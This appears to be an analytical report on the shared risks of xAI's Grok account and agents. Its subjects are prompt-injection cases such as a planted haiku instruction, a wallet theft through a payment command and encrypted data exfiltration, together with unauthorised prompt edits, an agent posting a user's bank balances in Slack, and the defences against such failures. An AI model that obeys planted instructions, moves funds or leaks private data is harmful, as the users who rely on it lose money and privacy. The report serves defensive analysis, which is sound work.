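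The example keeps the probability of failure fixed, but attackers choose their targets. Suppose finding a way to exploit one chatbot takes $5,000 worth of work. If every party uses a different chatbot, nobody will do that work to steal $100. If all 1,000 use the same one, the attacker breaks even at the 50th victim and can take up to $100,000. Sharing a system can therefore raise the expected loss as well as the standard deviation.

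Once the fraudsters behind the advert scheme on X knew that Grok would repeat a link from the "From:" field, they could use the trick from hundreds of accounts, under as many adverts as they could pay for. By contrast, the trick used in the May 2026 theft worked only on the one wallet that Grok's posts controlled.

### How far one fault reaches

The number of people a fault can affect depends largely on where it is.

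| Location of the fault | People it can affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A post or profile in one thread | Readers of that thread | The link under a promoted video |
| A page or post that a search finds | Anyone who asks about that subject | The hoax about Edward Crabtree |
| The system prompt | Anyone who tags the account | The "white genocide" replies |
| The model | Users of every product that runs on it | A general weakness to prompt injection |

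A single post on X can affect everyone who asks Grok about a subject. In February 2025 Willison described a test by Fabian Stelzer, who had noticed that Grok 3 seemed to search X before every answer. Stelzer posted a made-up word along with instructions to write a haiku about a product. When somebody later used that word in a question to Grok, it found the post and followed the instructions. Willison called X "one of the most hostile environments I could imagine" for prompt injection.

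Stelzer's made-up word kept the test harmless, since nobody would use it by accident. It also made the post easy for Grok to find. If an attacker chose a word people already use, their post would have to compete with every other post containing it.

Grok's inconsistency also limits how widely one planted source can mislead people. Its answers about the fake airport video in June 2025 contradicted one another, so users who rely on the same account don't necessarily get the same wrong answer.

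### Changes from inside xAI

To influence many replies at once, an outsider has to find a weakness, but an employee with the right access can edit the system prompt. According to xAI, employees did this without permission twice in early 2025.

In February, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee who used to work at OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. The incident came about two weeks before Grok began answering mentions, so the change affected the chatbot but not yet the public account.

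Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, because xAI let users read the prompt. His point is fair, but the problem was easy to see because the instruction named Musk and Trump. A vaguer instruction to prefer some kinds of source over others might have had a similar effect without attracting attention.

The second change, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, caused the replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Someone later deleted many of the replies. Platformer reported that xAI ignored journalists' questions for more than a day, then said that the change had bypassed its code review. xAI did not name the person responsible.

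Later that year, Grok's account posted about 8,500 English-language replies an hour. At that rate, a bad instruction left in place for four hours would be in the context of about 34,000 replies, though the one in May did not visibly affect every reply. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, Grok later expressed scepticism about the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same unauthorised change that had caused the remarks about South Africa. If xAI was right, readers could not have found all the affected answers by looking for irrelevant remarks about South Africa.

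xAI agreed to publish its system prompts and put them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI only partly kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts. It blamed several instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, but Willison noticed that one of them had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically, since people who checked Grok's prompts on GitHub had been reading an incomplete version.

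Internal review can stop a rogue employee, but it is much less useful against the reviewers' bosses. Musk controls the company and has strong political opinions, so users have to trust that he will not order a change. Babuschkin's denial covers only the February change.

Musk's opinions could also influence Grok without anyone ordering it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects such as the war in Gaza. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for the views of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction to use independent analysis. The tests Willison described used the chatbot, not the public account, but they show how one person's posts could affect the answers many people receive.

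### Why the risk may be smaller than it looks

Most of Grok's replies have very small audiences, and most concern different questions. If Grok misleads twenty people about a football transfer, the mistake will probably not spread beyond them. Readers can also consult other sources, and many people who tag Grok are not looking for an answer. Small audiences offer much less protection when the fault is in the system prompt, because it can affect every reply.

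The known financial losses are modest. The thief who used Grok to take up to $200,000 worth of DRB returned most of it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an attack on another AI agent, AIxbt, which sent the attacker about $100,000 in ETH. Neither theft spread to many other users. The record is too short to rule out a rare general failure, as the calculation for 21 months shows.

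The worst documented harm, the flood of sexualised images around New Year 2026, was not financial. It isn't quite a systemic failure by the definition used here, because the victims didn't depend on Grok and many had probably never used it. But it shows how much harm can follow when an operator gives everyone the same poorly restricted feature at once.

People usually notice public failures quickly. X users were the first to report the changes of February and May 2025, and they found the second within hours. A private assistant could give bad answers for much longer, because nobody else would see them. But these examples include only failures that were conspicuous enough to notice. In December 2024 Willison wrote that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found that Grok's system prompt included the user's name, handle and location. An attacker could plant text that used those details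 to change the answer for one person, or for everyone in one country, while other people who asked the same question saw nothing wrong. Rehberger reported this and related problems to xAI, which closed the reports as "Informational". xAI may have changed the design since.

Centralisation also makes problems easier to fix. When X restricted photo editing in January 2026, the new rule applied to the account's users everywhere. If a thousand groups had each run their own image bot, someone would have had to persuade every group to adopt it.

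A large operator can also afford better security. Suppose that moving all 1,000 parties in the example to one well-defended chatbot cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, but means that they all fail together. The expected loss falls from $1,000 to $100 a month, but the standard deviation is about $3,160, ten times what it was when they failed independently. The parties would benefit, since each loses at most $100, but an insurer that a $100,000 claim would bankrupt might not. The operator also has to keep the defences in place. Bankr protected Grok's wallet with one rule, then lost that protection when it rewrote its agent.

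For now, the public accounts are a large-scale shared source of error, but the evidence doesn't show that they are a systemic financial risk. Few programs are known to spend money in response to the accounts' posts. The risk would be greater if many people let the same model act for them without checking each action. Companies worked to make that easier for much of 2026.

### Payments

So far, the new payment features are in private products that use the Grok name, not in the account that people tag on X. On 31 August 2026, the crypto payments company MoonPay launched its payment tool PayBox inside the Grok chatbot. *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that users can ask Grok to buy crypto, lend it for interest or book a flight. Grok prepares the transaction, and the user approves it with a *passkey*, a login credential that people usually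 unlock with a fingerprint or face scan.

MoonPay's *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026) explains that neither the company nor the AI can use a wallet's key alone. With passkey approval switched on, a sentence from Grok is therefore not enough to move money, whereas it was enough in the theft of May 2026. But users can switch to an "autonomous" mode in which the AI spends within limits they have set, according to The Paypers' *MoonPay expands PayBox payment tool to Grok*. A limit of $100 caps what each user can lose, but not how many users an attacker could rob with the same trick.

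Other companies are moving in the same direction. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that a person must review each purchase before an agent gets the means to pay, but that Stripe plans to let people choose when agents can skip this step. Visa connected OpenAI to its payment system in June 2026. In Axios's *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), a Visa executive says that what people learn from language models already influences more than one in five transactions. Visa has an interest in that figure being high, and it doesn't measure how many purchases agents make.

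The payment method affects how much of a loss people could recover. A flaw that made thousands of agents overspend on cards would cause many disputes. The same flaw in agents with crypto wallets could cause permanent losses because, as Marino and Juels point out, crypto transfers are final.

Grok Bot, xAI's agent for everyday work, can pay by card. In October 2026 Musk told followers that they could photograph their credit card, "drop it in the chat" and let the agent find and order what they wanted. The next day he demonstrated this with a Lego order and posted a screenshot showing the order number, an e-mail address and the last four digits of the card. *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers to Let Grok Control Their Credit Cards* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a user called Enderman then claimed to have tricked Lego's customer service bot into cancelling the order. Musk insisted that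 nobody had cancelled it. If Enderman's claim was true, the weak point was Lego's bot, which accepted details from a public post as proof of identity.

Musk's suggestion contradicts xAI's help pages. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated on 23 November, tells users to keep payment details out of the chat and offers a storage feature called Vault. The agent can use a card saved there at checkout without separate approval each time. The same page states that the agent can see the card's number and security code, but xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* states that it fills in cards without seeing them. A user who read only the second page could underestimate what the agent might reveal.

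Grok Bot can also search and read public posts on X, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. A stranger's post can therefore enter the context of an agent that has a saved card and is logged in to its owner's accounts. xAI's main protection is Auto Review, a separate model that checks each action before the agent takes it. Auto Review does not treat text from web pages or e-mails as a request from the user. It is on by default, but xAI warns users not to rely on it alone. There seems to be no published case of a post on X making Grok Bot spend money.

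xAI gives each user a separate virtual computer, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically get into the others. That makes failures less correlated. Auto Review has the opposite effect, because a planted instruction that got past it for one user would have a good chance of getting past it for others.

### Shared workplaces

The first widely reported leak from Grok Bot apparently involved no attacker. In early October 2026, the investor and company founder Shane Mac said that the agent had posted a breakdown of his personal bank balances and spending in a company Slack channel. The message appeared under his name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances* (Tangermann, 2026) reproduced the agent's reply to Mac's complaint, which began "That's on me" and promised to delete the post.

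*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. This fits xAI's description of the product, in which one person can run several agents, but they all use the same files and logged-in browser sessions, and the Slack connection posts as the user. An agent meant for household finances could therefore post in an employer's Slack. xAI tells users not to treat separate agents as a security boundary.

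The risk extends to colleagues when a company uses a Team Bot, an agent that several people share. Any passwords, apps or files its managers add are available in every teammate's chat with it. Administrators on xAI's most expensive type of plan can make Auto Review compulsory, but that setting is off by default. When it is off, a Team Bot skips the review in chats where nobody can answer a request for approval. By default, people in the company's Slack workspace who aren't on the team can also use some Team Bots.

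Mac's leak exposed one person's finances. In November 2026, a flaw in xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, exposed sensitive data from thousands of users at once, according to *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026). The victims included xAI itself, by then called SpaceXSI, which had been relying on its own product.

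## Defences at each step and who is expected to supply them

xAI and X can add defences at every step from a stranger's mention of Grok to the moment the account posts its reply. What a payment bot then does with the post is up to whoever built the bot.

| Defence | Who can add it | What it would stop | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as data | xAI | Orders hidden in a thread or web page | Little, but it can't cover the mention itself |
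| Training the model to resist | xAI | Familiar kinds of injection and abusive requests | Refusals of some harmless requests |
| Checking the finished reply | xAI or X | Threats and payment commands | False alarms and a short delay |
| Removing links and tags | xAI or X | Links under adverts, some commands to other bots | Sources that readers could have checked |
| Limiting surges of similar requests | X | Crowds pressing for abuse of one person | Slower answers about breaking news |
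| Restricting risky features | xAI and X | Abusive edits of photographs | Some legitimate edits |
| Limits on payments | The payment bot's builder | Most theft through a forged or induced command | Slower payments, especially to new recipients |

### Marking text and training the model

In their study of crypto agents, Patlan and colleagues divide the context into four parts:

c = (p, d, k, h)

In this notation, p is the user's prompt, d is outside data, k is fixed background knowledge, and h is the history of earlier conversations. Marking the outside data as untrusted protected the agent from a plain request for money, but was much less effective against false records in the conversation history.

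A public chatbot account also can't assume that its prompts are trustworthy. An assistant that reads its owner's e-mail gets its prompt from the owner and its data from strangers, so marking the data separates trusted text from untrusted text. On X, the prompt comes from a stranger too. xAI can't solve this by telling Grok to treat mentions purely as data, because Grok then couldn't answer anyone.

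Marking can protect an innocent user who asks about a post containing a hidden instruction, but it does much less when the person tagging Grok is the attacker. It would not have stopped the September 2025 advert scheme, which involved no hidden instruction.

Training can cover direct requests as well. A model can learn to refuse to write threats, no matter who asks. Extra training was also the best defence against false memories in Patlan and colleagues' tests. But stricter training also makes a model refuse more honest requests. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot to translate Morse code is a hobbyist or a puzzle solver, so refusing all such requests would make the model less useful in order to prevent a very rare theft.

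### How far to trust a model's resistance

Recent models resist these attacks much better than older ones did. Attacks on the best models succeeded 55.1% of the time in Patlan and colleagues' 2025 memory tests and never in Wang and colleagues' 2026 reconstruction of the wallet theft. The two tests used different attacks, so the improvement is smaller than these figures suggest.

Passing every test is also limited evidence that a model is safe. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass 100 independent tests in a row 37% of the time. Researchers need about 300 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even then, the result applies only to the attacks they tried, and a real attacker can look for others.

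The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. A rate of 0.1% would be good if the failures were rude jokes, but theft is different. One estimate valued the tokens in the May 2026 theft at $174,000. A 0.1% chance of taking that much is worth an average of $174 per attempt, and posting on X costs almost nothing.

*Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that researchers found a way to make Grok disclose users' chats and other personal information. They told xAI in June, and the attack still worked when the article appeared on 20 August. Attackers often disguise an instruction so that a filter misses it but the model can still understand it. The article argues that language models cannot cure the underlying problem, which leaves developers adding guardrails that limit the harm without removing its cause.

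David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that a complete fix will come, and xAI tells its customers not to rely on Auto Review alone.

### Checking the finished reply

Checking the finished reply works well against attacks that leave recognisable words in it. CryptoSlate recommends that software decode any encoded text in a reply and classify the result before the account posts it. In the wallet theft, Grok's reply contained an instruction to transfer tokens, a wallet address and the name of a payment bot. Very few legitimate replies contain all three, so X could hold back any reply that does with little disruption to users.

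The same check would do little about a false verdict. When Grok named "Edward Crabtree" as the hero of Bondi Beach, its reply looked like any other answer about the news. A checker would have needed the correct name, and for the first few hours it would have been searching for it on the same web as Grok.

Removing every link from Grok's replies would have ended the advert scheme at once, but it would also make Grok's verdicts harder to check, and most already come without a source or a link. A narrower rule could remove addresses that came from the thread or the advert and keep those Grok found through its own search. This would not help against a planted website, because Grok's search could find it.

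Removing tags would be less disruptive. X could have Grok write a payment bot's name without the @ sign, so readers would still understand the reply but the bot wouldn't be notified. This might not be enough on its own. CryptoSlate describes Bankrbot as watching public posts for text that looks like a command, and a bot that does this could find a command without being tagged.

### Surges and risky features

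Crowds are easier to detect than single attackers because their requests cluster. X could count the requests about each person within an hour and hold Grok's replies when the count passes a threshold. That might have stopped much of the abuse of Will Stancil in July 2025. But news also causes surges. In June 2025, most of the people who asked Grok about the fake airport video presumably wanted to know whether it was real.

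When requests about one person suddenly surge, X could pause pictures and violent text about that person. When many people ask the same factual question, X could have someone check one answer and let Grok repeat it. This would have stopped Grok from contradicting itself about the airport. But if the checked answer were wrong, everyone who asked would get the same wrong answer.

Limits on individual users would also help. In Fontana and colleagues' data from early 2026, 839 users were responsible for 1,526 confirmed cases of sexualised imagery. If X had suspended each user after the first case, and none had returned with new accounts, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. The other 55% were first offences, which only a check on the request or the picture could have stopped.

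For photographs, restricting the feature itself is more reliable than judging each request. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that a paywall like the one X introduced in January 2026 changes only who can ask for an edit, so the software still has to decide which edits to allow. Musk said on 14 January that, with adult content switched on, Grok was meant to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. To apply that rule, the software must recognise a real person, which it can do fairly easily when somebody uploads a photograph but less easily when they describe a face in words.

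Restrictions annoy people who liked the feature as it was. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) quotes complaints about Grok that Gizmodo obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission. One user wrote that a picture and prompts that used to produce videos now failed every time. The complaints show that the moderation had an effect, but not how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

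### Why checks on payments are firmer

A program that moves money can check an address against a list and an amount against a maximum without interpreting language, so no wording in a post will change the result. CryptoSlate recommends letting the model suggest a transfer while separate code decides whether the recipient, token, blockchain, amount and timing are all permitted. If any of them isn't, the code stops the payment or holds it for a person to review.

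The theft of 4 May would have met several obstacles under such a system. The attacker's address would not have been on a list of approved recipients. A request for confirmation would have gone to the wallet's owner, if it had one, and not to the person who had tagged Grok. A spending limit would have let some of the money go but capped the loss:

maximum loss = daily limit × days until somebody notices

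With a limit of $500 a day and three days' delay, the loss would be $1,500, under 1% of what the attacker took. For a thinly traded asset such as DRB, a limit set in tokens would be safer, since an attacker might be able to move the price.

These rules make the agent less convenient. People use Bankrbot partly because they can send tokens to anyone on X with one sentence, and a list of approved recipients stops them from doing this with anyone new. Patlan and colleagues consider a stricter option, a wallet that can receive money and report its balance but cannot send anything. They think this would be impractical for many users, who want the agent to trade for them.

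The owner has to approve payments through a channel that the model can't write to, such as a fingerprint check on their phone. If the owner approves them by typing "yes" in the same chat, an attacker can plant a false record of approval, as Patlan and colleagues did in their tests. An owner who receives fifty requests a day may stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only about new recipients and large amounts.

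CryptoSlate also proposes a separate review whenever a wallet gains new powers, as Grok's did through the membership NFT. Without such a review, a stranger might be able to remove a spending limit by sending a gift.

### What Bankr changed

Besides announcing the stronger block on Grok's account, Bankr's founder pointed customers to three controls that were already available:

- Customers can restrict an API key (a password that lets another program use the account) to certain internet addresses.
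- They can limit what each key is allowed to do.
- They can stop Bankrbot from acting on their account's replies on X.

Bankr's documentation also describes a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients.

The first two controls would not have prevented the theft, because the command came through a public reply, not an API key. The third would have, but someone has to switch it on. Nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so the wallet depended on the block that Bankr maintained.

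The block also covers only Grok. Because Bankr creates wallets automatically, another company's chatbot could acquire one too. Keeping payments from replies switched off until an owner turns them on would be safer. Ordinary customers would have to change a setting once, and an account with no human owner would never become a source of payment commands by accident.

### The "neutral tool" argument

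xAI is responsible for supplying many of these defences, but in court it has put the responsibility on users. In January 2026, during the undressing trend, X's Safety account similarly warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

On 14 July xAI sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that this is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over its own system's output. In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses the man of writing prompts to defeat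 its safeguards.

xAI wants more than damages for breach of its terms. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that the company is relying on an *indemnity clause*, a promise by the user to cover xAI's losses. If the court agrees, the man would have to pay for claims that his victims bring against xAI.

xAI has a reasonable case for its position. The user chooses the photograph and writes the request, and xAI's terms forbid sexual edits of real people. The complaint also cites 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026, which it says led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, although several reports may concern one person and arrests take time.

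"Neutral" is a poor description of Grok, because its output changed so much with xAI's own decisions. The number of images Grok posted rose about fourteenfold within days of X adding a photo editing feature and Musk joining in the joke. Grok's account also publishes the images Grok makes, whereas ordinary photo software leaves publishing to the user.

The indemnity clause doesn't resolve the victims' complaint either. The victims never agreed to xAI's terms, and the clause determines only whether xAI or the user pays. Few individuals could afford to pay a large judgment for the company.

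The "user control" defence is even weaker when someone has planted text, because the user who tagged Grok may be innocent. xAI made this argument about a user who allegedly knew exactly what he wanted, which is the easiest case in which to defend it.

### The suits against xAI

Victims have sued xAI in several courts. According to one suit described by Techdirt, a man used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images of his stepdaughter, choosing it because it was less restrictive than other models. xAI allegedly reported him but sent only the original photograph, then did not respond when police asked for the generated images and his internet address. If this is true, xAI was slow to support the kind of prosecution that its "neutral tool" argument depends on.

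Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports another proposed class action, in a California federal court, which alleges that xAI feeds abusive images back into Grok's training. Stanciuc also mentions a claim in London's High Court about whether a developer is liable for what its users make.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits under existing consumer protection laws against SpaceX, X and the companies formerly called xAI. Both states argue that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon adds that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) highlights the allegation that xAI designed one of Grok's settings to produce nudity, which contradicts the idea that Grok is a neutral tool.

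The states' approach avoids part of the argument about who made each picture. If X told people that Grok had protections it didn't have, that statement was the company's own, whatever users did later. X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit such images, that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened them.

Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000. Popular AI notes that the total depends on what counts as a violation. Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. Ten violations would cost at most $250,000, a trivial sum for SpaceX, so a court order to change Grok could matter more than the penalties.

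Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge refused to block a Minnesota law against sexually explicit AI deepfakes. X's owner, SpaceXAI, had also challenged this law, with support from the Trump administration's Justice Department.

### Britain and the European Union

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and had not announced a decision by mid-October. By then it was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints after X changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not verified their age. It also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised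 pictures when users said the subject had not consented, but doesn't date the finding.

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The European Commission also has an open investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. The earliest must predate the launch of Grok's public account in March 2025, but that doesn't excuse the omission from the latest. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and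 that platforms should not be able to omit such a service from their reports.

One of those reports called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" and still rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly have reviewed surges of requests by hand.

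Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban is aimed partly at "nudification" apps built for the purpose. *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, May 2026) reports that the agreed ban also covers systems marketed without reasonable measures to prevent such images. It can therefore apply to a general product like Grok even if its maker never intended that use.

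That comes close to rejecting the "neutral tool" argument for this kind of image. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards providers need. A company can still argue that its safeguards were adequate and that a determined user got past them, but it has to have some.

The ban may not cover everything that happened on X. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text, which refers to a person's "intimate parts" and to "sexually explicit activities". A picture of someone in a bikini, the subject of the original joke, may show neither. Many of the later requests, for a shorter hem or a thinner fabric, could also fall outside the ban. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so its scope may become clearer.

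The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. In June one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully settled how to divide the work (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). The Commission's announcement doesn't specify who would handle a complaint about Grok.

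On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It did not ask X, perhaps because it was already investigating the company. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X.

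A second duty, which took effect on the same day, requires companies whose generative AI was on the EU market before August 2026 to mark its output in machine-readable form. If the mark survived in a short post, a payment bot could use it to refuse commands written by any company's model. There is no sign that any payment bot does this yet.

### The wallet theft

No regulator appears to have acted over the theft from Grok's wallet, and the coverage includes no report of an investigation, fine or charge. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both list the theft, but they only keep records and can't penalise anyone. An authority could have made inquiries in private, but there has been no public sign of it in seven months.

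This differs from the image cases because the pictures harmed many identifiable people, including children, and several countries already had laws that applied. The theft involved one wallet with no clear owner, and most of the money came back.

No court or regulator has therefore had to decide whether xAI or Bankr was at fault, or whether a company that accepts payment commands from public posts must offer spending limits. For now, customers have to demand safeguards themselves, and CryptoSlate lists the ones it says crypto investors should demand before they connect a wallet to an agent.
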